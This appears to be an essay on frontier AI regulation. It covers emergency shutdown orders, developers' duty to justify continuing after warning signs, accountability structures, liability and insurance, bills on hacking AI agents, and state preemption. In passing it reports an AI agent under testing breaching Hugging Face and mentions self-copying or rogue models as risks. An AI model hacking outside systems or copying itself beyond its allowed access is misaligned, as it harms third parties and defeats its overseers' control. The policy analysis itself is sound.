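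Slow dangers don't need emergency powers, since there is time for an ordinary procedure, but the law has to provide one. American consumer product law has both kinds of procedure. For an imminent hazard, the safety commission can go straight to a federal court. For a substantial but less urgent hazard, it can order a company to stop selling the product after a formal hearing. The FRONTIER Act has only the emergency procedure. Adding the slower one would also make officials less likely to stretch the meaning of "imminent", because they would no longer have to call every serious problem an emergency.

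### Free to stop, but needing a reason to continue

A regulator will usually hear of a new danger after the developer does, so California's recommendations put the first duty to contain a problem on the developer and bring in the state when the company cannot or will not act. That leaves open how much discretion the developer should have in the meantime. One option is to let it stop whenever it likes but require it to state its grounds for continuing.

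Suppose a warning sign appears in a model, and stopping for ten days to investigate would cost the company $200 million. If the danger is real, continuing would do $5 billion of damage, of which the company would bear 5%, or $250 million. The company expects to save money by stopping only if it thinks the danger is more than 80% likely to be real. If nobody else loses anything from the pause, stopping is worthwhile for society as a whole when that likelihood is above 4%.

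A company that stops under these conditions has probably seen something serious, and an official has little reason to overrule it. A decision to continue deserves more suspicion, because anywhere from 4% to 80% the company benefits from continuing when it should stop. For the same reason, the delegation model also supported a ceiling on release, with the company free to decide below it.

It is hard to say when the duty to give reasons begins if nobody foresaw the danger. A law could tie the duty to the developer's written assumptions, such as OpenAI's assumption that an agent in training could not reach the internet. If an event contradicted one of these assumptions, the developer would have to pause the affected work until a named executive had explained in writing why it was safe to resume. The regulator would get a copy and could issue an emergency order if the explanation was poor. Developers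 would then be tempted to write down fewer assumptions, so the regulator would need to require a minimum set.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei's outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds the company must meet before going further. But he opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. His critics think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

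"Grounds" should mean good reasons rather than proof. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. But if developers only had to write an explanation, their legal departments would soon supply standard paragraphs. Developers would have a reason to write the explanation carefully if the regulator could reject it.

A developer's freedom to withhold or withdraw a model also needs a limit. Holding back a new model leaves customers where they were, but withdrawing one that a hospital network uses, or citing safety to cut off a rival that builds on it, can do real damage. A developer should therefore give notice before withdrawing an existing service, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

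### When stopping does harm

The 4% figure assumed that only the company lost money from the pause. If Kestrel also helps defenders repair software, ten days without it might lead to $300 million in losses from attacks. The pause would then cost $500 million in all, and the danger would have to be at least 10% likely to justify it. If the losses from attacks came to $5 billion, pausing would be a mistake even if the danger were certain.

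This is the best objection to a strong emergency power, and the June controls are a real example, since they left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Officials are also unlikely to be blamed for such losses, because few people will ever learn that a hospital was attacked through a flaw Kestrel would have found.

The objection shows that officials should make an order as narrow as the danger allows, not that they should wait for certainty. Some of the damage from a wrong order is reversible, because the Secretary can switch a model back on, whereas a stolen or self-copied model may be impossible to recover. Section 8 lets the Secretary exempt vetted defenders, but it does not require anyone to consider how the order will harm them. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires rules that take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure. The measures to be considered include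 slowing a system down, disabling one capability and moving users to an earlier version.

Congress could combine the two by requiring every emergency order to state who will be worse off without the model and why a narrower restriction would not be enough. That statement might be a single paragraph on the first night, but the Secretary should be able to provide a fuller one by the seventh day, when a judge reads it.

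## Who answers to the public for these decisions?

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify a decision to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The Secretary is accountable in this sense to the judge who reads an emergency order on the seventh day, because the judge can ask why a narrower order would not be enough and cancel the order if the answer is poor. A developer that publishes a long safety report has explained itself, but it is accountable only if some reader can impose consequences for a bad explanation.

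| Who decides | Who can demand an explanation | What they can do | How the public comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Shareholders | Replace the directors or sue them | Hardly at all, unless a statute adds a duty |
| Licensed auditor | The licensing official | Revoke the licence | Through that official |
| Agency | The president, Congress and the courts | Dismiss its head, cut its budget or cancel its decision | Through elections |
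| Court | A higher court | Reverse the judgment | Through Congress, which can change most laws a court applies |
| Legislature | Voters | Vote members out | Directly, but every few years and on many issues at once |

Small details of a law can weaken these links. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on verifiers and emergency orders, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who writes most of the rules, without a Senate vote. The Secretary would also have to publish final emergency orders but not provisional ones (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Congress would see a provisional order, but voters might learn the reasons for a 45-day shutdown only if a legislator or the developer told them.

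### Those who bear the risk

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Many people would extend it to companies whose decisions can endanger strangers. If criminals use Kestrel, the imaginary model with strong hacking ability, to shut down a hospital, the patients may never have used it or owned a share in its developer. Customers can cancel their subscriptions and shareholders can sell their shares, but nobody chose either group to speak for the patients. Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

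This argument applies even if the developer judges every model correctly, because its managers would still be choosing how much danger other people live with. The developer's greater knowledge of its model is therefore not a sufficient reply. But the argument doesn't require a public vote on each release. A legislature could decide, after a debate, to leave releases to the companies, and voters could later elect a legislature that reversed the decision. The public also includes patients waiting for a medicine that a withheld model might help to find, and they have as good a claim to be heard as people who fear an attack.

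One reply is that legislatures are too slow. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, started with a 269-page draft that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider, so they split it into 11 bills. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those cleared in July had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

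Companies also influence what legislatures do. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, a report on a bill the developer drafted itself, describes Congress as "heavily lobbied by Big Tech". These are good reasons to let an agency fill in the details, though companies lobby agencies too. They do little to justify leaving the decision with the companies, which do much of the lobbying.

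Another reply is that voters can't judge technical risk. Very few could say, for example, whether Kestrel's two safeguards would fail together. But voters don't have to assess the risk themselves, just as they don't have to inspect nuclear reactors. They elect people who set the goal and appoint specialists to work towards it. Specialists who agree that a release carries a 1% chance of disaster can still disagree about whether to accept that risk, and their training gives them no special authority on that question.

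The objection about people abroad is harder to answer. A model released in San Francisco can help someone attack a hospital in Manila, where the patients vote for neither Congress nor California's legislature. The June export controls cut off foreign users who had no say in them. An American law protects foreigners mainly from dangers that Americans also face, and Congress has little reason to care about an attack that could only happen elsewhere. The European Union can restrict a model in its own market, but a developer might stop serving a small country that tried to do the same. National legislation therefore gives a say to only some of the people at risk, though far more of them than a company's board does.

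### What pollsters asked

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. An Annenberg survey in early 2026 found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

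The majorities are large and cross party lines, but the questions were broad. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so someone who mainly wanted to protect medical records would have chosen the same answer as someone afraid of biological weapons. None of the questions was about whether a company, an auditor, an official or a court should decide what may be released. The results are good evidence that Americans want more public control, but very weak evidence that they want any particular kind.

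The exit polls from the November midterms have a similar problem. NBC found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. That 56% would include both voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of rogue agents. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described a similar result as being about "AI data centers", which is narrower.

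A bigger sample would not separate them. The research firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), but that margin covers only chance variation in who was interviewed.

Voters' views on AI and data centres are connected. CBS News found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres in their communities. The local ballot measures are clearer evidence, but only about data centres. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 contests, and voters sided against the industry in all but one. A legislator could fairly conclude from the November elections that voters want Congress to do something about AI, but not that they voted for a licence or a ban.

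### A committee and a trust

Public opinion has little influence on a company's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such corporations must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the wider public, sue to enforce that duty. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

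OpenAI also has duties to public officials. It began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop it from reorganising its business in 2025. That October, they agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can require further safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings. On questions of safety and security, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

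If directors follow that last condition, it removes much of the bias that made discretion a problem in the delegation model. The committee's power also goes beyond the Preparedness Framework, because it doesn't depend on a threshold written in advance. Voters in Delaware and California elect the two officials who can hold OpenAI to the agreements.

The weakness is that the attorneys general would have to know when to act. The conditions they announced include advance notice of significant changes in governance, but no duty to explain each release to the public. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when it reorganised, so they were overseeing a company they also ran. The agreements give the committee a real veto, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it considered using it and decided against it.

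Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve certain risk reports, but it has more power over who runs the company than over its products. Its trustees own no stake in the company and, under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, can choose a majority of its directors. The board can replace the chief executive, who therefore has some reason to listen to the trustees.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company elects them. Under the 2023 plan, sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The right to enforce the trust agreement in court belonged to the company and groups of long-standing shareholders. The Trust may well make Anthropic more careful, but it is accountable mainly to itself and, in the last resort, to investors. OpenAI's arrangement gives the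 public a better way to hold the company to account, through two elected officials.

### Paying for damage afterwards

Under liability, the developer decides what to release and pays if that decision harms others. No official has to approve Kestrel, and nobody has to write a capability threshold. A developer that expects to pay for the damage from an attack has a reason to use what it knows about the model to prevent one.

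Liability works best when the developer can afford to pay for the damage. Steven Shavell analysed cases where the responsible party can't in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can pay at most $20 billion loses as much in a $20 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it takes too little care to prevent the larger one.

Suppose Kestrel has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a safeguard costing $300 million would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected damage, so the developer ought to buy it. Whether it will depends on how much it can pay and on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and in this case reasonable care means buying the safeguard.

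| Legal rule and what the developer can pay | Its expected cost with the safeguard | Its expected cost without it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, able to pay everything | $1.3 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, able to pay $20 billion | $500 million | $400 million | No |
| Negligence, able to pay $20 billion | $300 million | $400 million | Yes |
| The same, but victims win only half their cases | $300 million | $200 million | No |

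In the second row, the safeguard saves the developer only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Negligence does better in the third row because a developer that buys the safeguard owes nothing, even if the disaster happens. But that result depends on a court recognising that the safeguard was necessary, and on victims being able to prove that the developer left it out. Because the technology is new and the tests are confidential, the fourth row may be closer to the truth.

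The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on AI, has published a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that the model had a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. The full text of the bill, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), justifies this by finding that the damage could exceed what any victim or downstream company "can absorb or insure". The largest disasters may also exceed what the developer can absorb or insure, so the bill would solve the problem of proof but leave the problem in the second row.

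In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy: courts would add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example, $80 billion of the damage would go unpaid. If the same weakness causes a hundred small, similar incidents for every catastrophe, a court could add $800 million to the damages for each incident. The developer would expect two such incidents without the safeguard and one with it, so the safeguard would save it $800 million in punitive damages as well as the original $200 million, for a total equal to the $1 billion that the safeguard is worth to society.

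American constitutional law makes that remedy difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. If the small incident cost a victim $10 million, an extra $800 million in punitive damages would be 80 times the loss. A court would also have to estimate how close the incident came to a catastrophe, which is about as hard as estimating the risk before release.

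Compulsory insurance is another option, and American nuclear law has used it since 1957. Reactor owners must buy insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these make about $16 billion available, but the same law caps what owners owe. An insurer that has to pay for Kestrel's mistakes would want to test the model and could charge more for weak safeguards. It might also refuse to cover a danger with no past claims, so compulsory insurance could let unelected insurers decide which models may be released.

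Some proposals would weaken liability where the damage is greatest. In April OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, S.B. 3444, that would protect developers from certain lawsuits over critical harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that, to qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and not have acted intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could escape liability for a disaster but would still be liable for a smaller accident. The bill would reward disclosure, but that benefit seems too small to justify the loss of liability.

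### Two bills about hacking agents

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets prosecutors and victims take hackers to court. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) notes that one offence under the Act covers damage caused recklessly, and suggests that a company might be liable if it disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But that offence also requires intentional access to the computer. No OpenAI employee is known to have intended the July breach of Hugging Face, and it is unsettled whether an agent's conduct counts as the company's intention.

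The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would make that gap matter less. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that their agent could hack but failed to use "reasonable safeguards". Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop such conduct.

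OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the breach began, so under this bill it could hardly claim not to have known about that ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The "reasonable care" duty in S.B. 1047 raises much the same question, but this bill confines it to hacking. Executives could face prison, which Murphy presents as the point of the bill. Unlike fines and damages, a personal penalty still deters someone whose company can't pay.

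Trahan's CLAIM Act would also create a right to sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes what may be the same bill, a draft that a House Democrat floated on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Letting victims sue matters because an attorney general may be too busy to sue, or too friendly with the company.

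Contracts can shift the cost of an AI's mistakes from the developer to its customers. One large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). An injured person outside the contract can still sue the developer. But if the contract also requires the customer to reimburse the developer, a small firm could have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could have fixed. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress consider limits on such clauses. It also recommends joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole amount from any company that shares responsibility.

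### Which public decides?

If developers answer to the public through both liability and regulation, someone has to decide whether that means the public of a state or of the whole country. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would preempt (override) some state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

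All three states had already passed their laws, so a state could argue that the word "new" excludes its existing duties. The list of subjects is also odd, because it covers any state requirement that a developer get certification or approval before release but doesn't plainly cover a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later removed. A court might therefore strike down a state's publication duties and leave a much stricter law standing.

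States would keep their generally applicable laws, so California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties. But if a verifier had assessed the developer and the US Attorney General sued it over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. It would resume only if the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A weak federal settlement might therefore end a strong state case, and voters in that state could not remove the official who agreed to it.

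The best argument for one national rule is legitimacy. Everyone in the country bears the risk from a frontier model, but only Californians elect the legislature that wrote the country's first law on the subject. Texans are exposed to models released under California's rules but can't vote to change those rules.

The industry's main argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but those cover far more than frontier safety, so the estimate is very weak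 evidence of what it costs to comply with the three similar frontier laws.

In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed an earlier draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. One signer, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had already seen his own frontier AI bill fail, although no federal statute blocked it. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House told a Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, though the primary was not a verdict on his bill, just as the midterms were not a verdict on AI.

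Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its own draft federal law, which became public in October, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as strong, which critics who prefer the FRONTIER Act may doubt. A federal law that displaces state duties without deciding how much safety is enough would leave that decision to the developer instead of the state or national public.

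Trahan's revision, which would turn section 9 into a federal minimum, fits the legitimacy argument better than the original clause. The whole country would set the minimum requirements for developers, and a state whose voters wanted more protection could add it. People in other states might sometimes wait longer for a model because of that state's law, but the law would not expose them to more danger.

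Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose the federal Act required a report on any loss of control within 72 hours, while a state required one within 24 hours but only if someone had been hurt. Each law would be stricter in one respect. A judge who had to choose between them would be making policy, even though a developer could easily obey both. Congress could avoid most such disputes by overriding a state duty only when obeying it would make a developer break the federal one.
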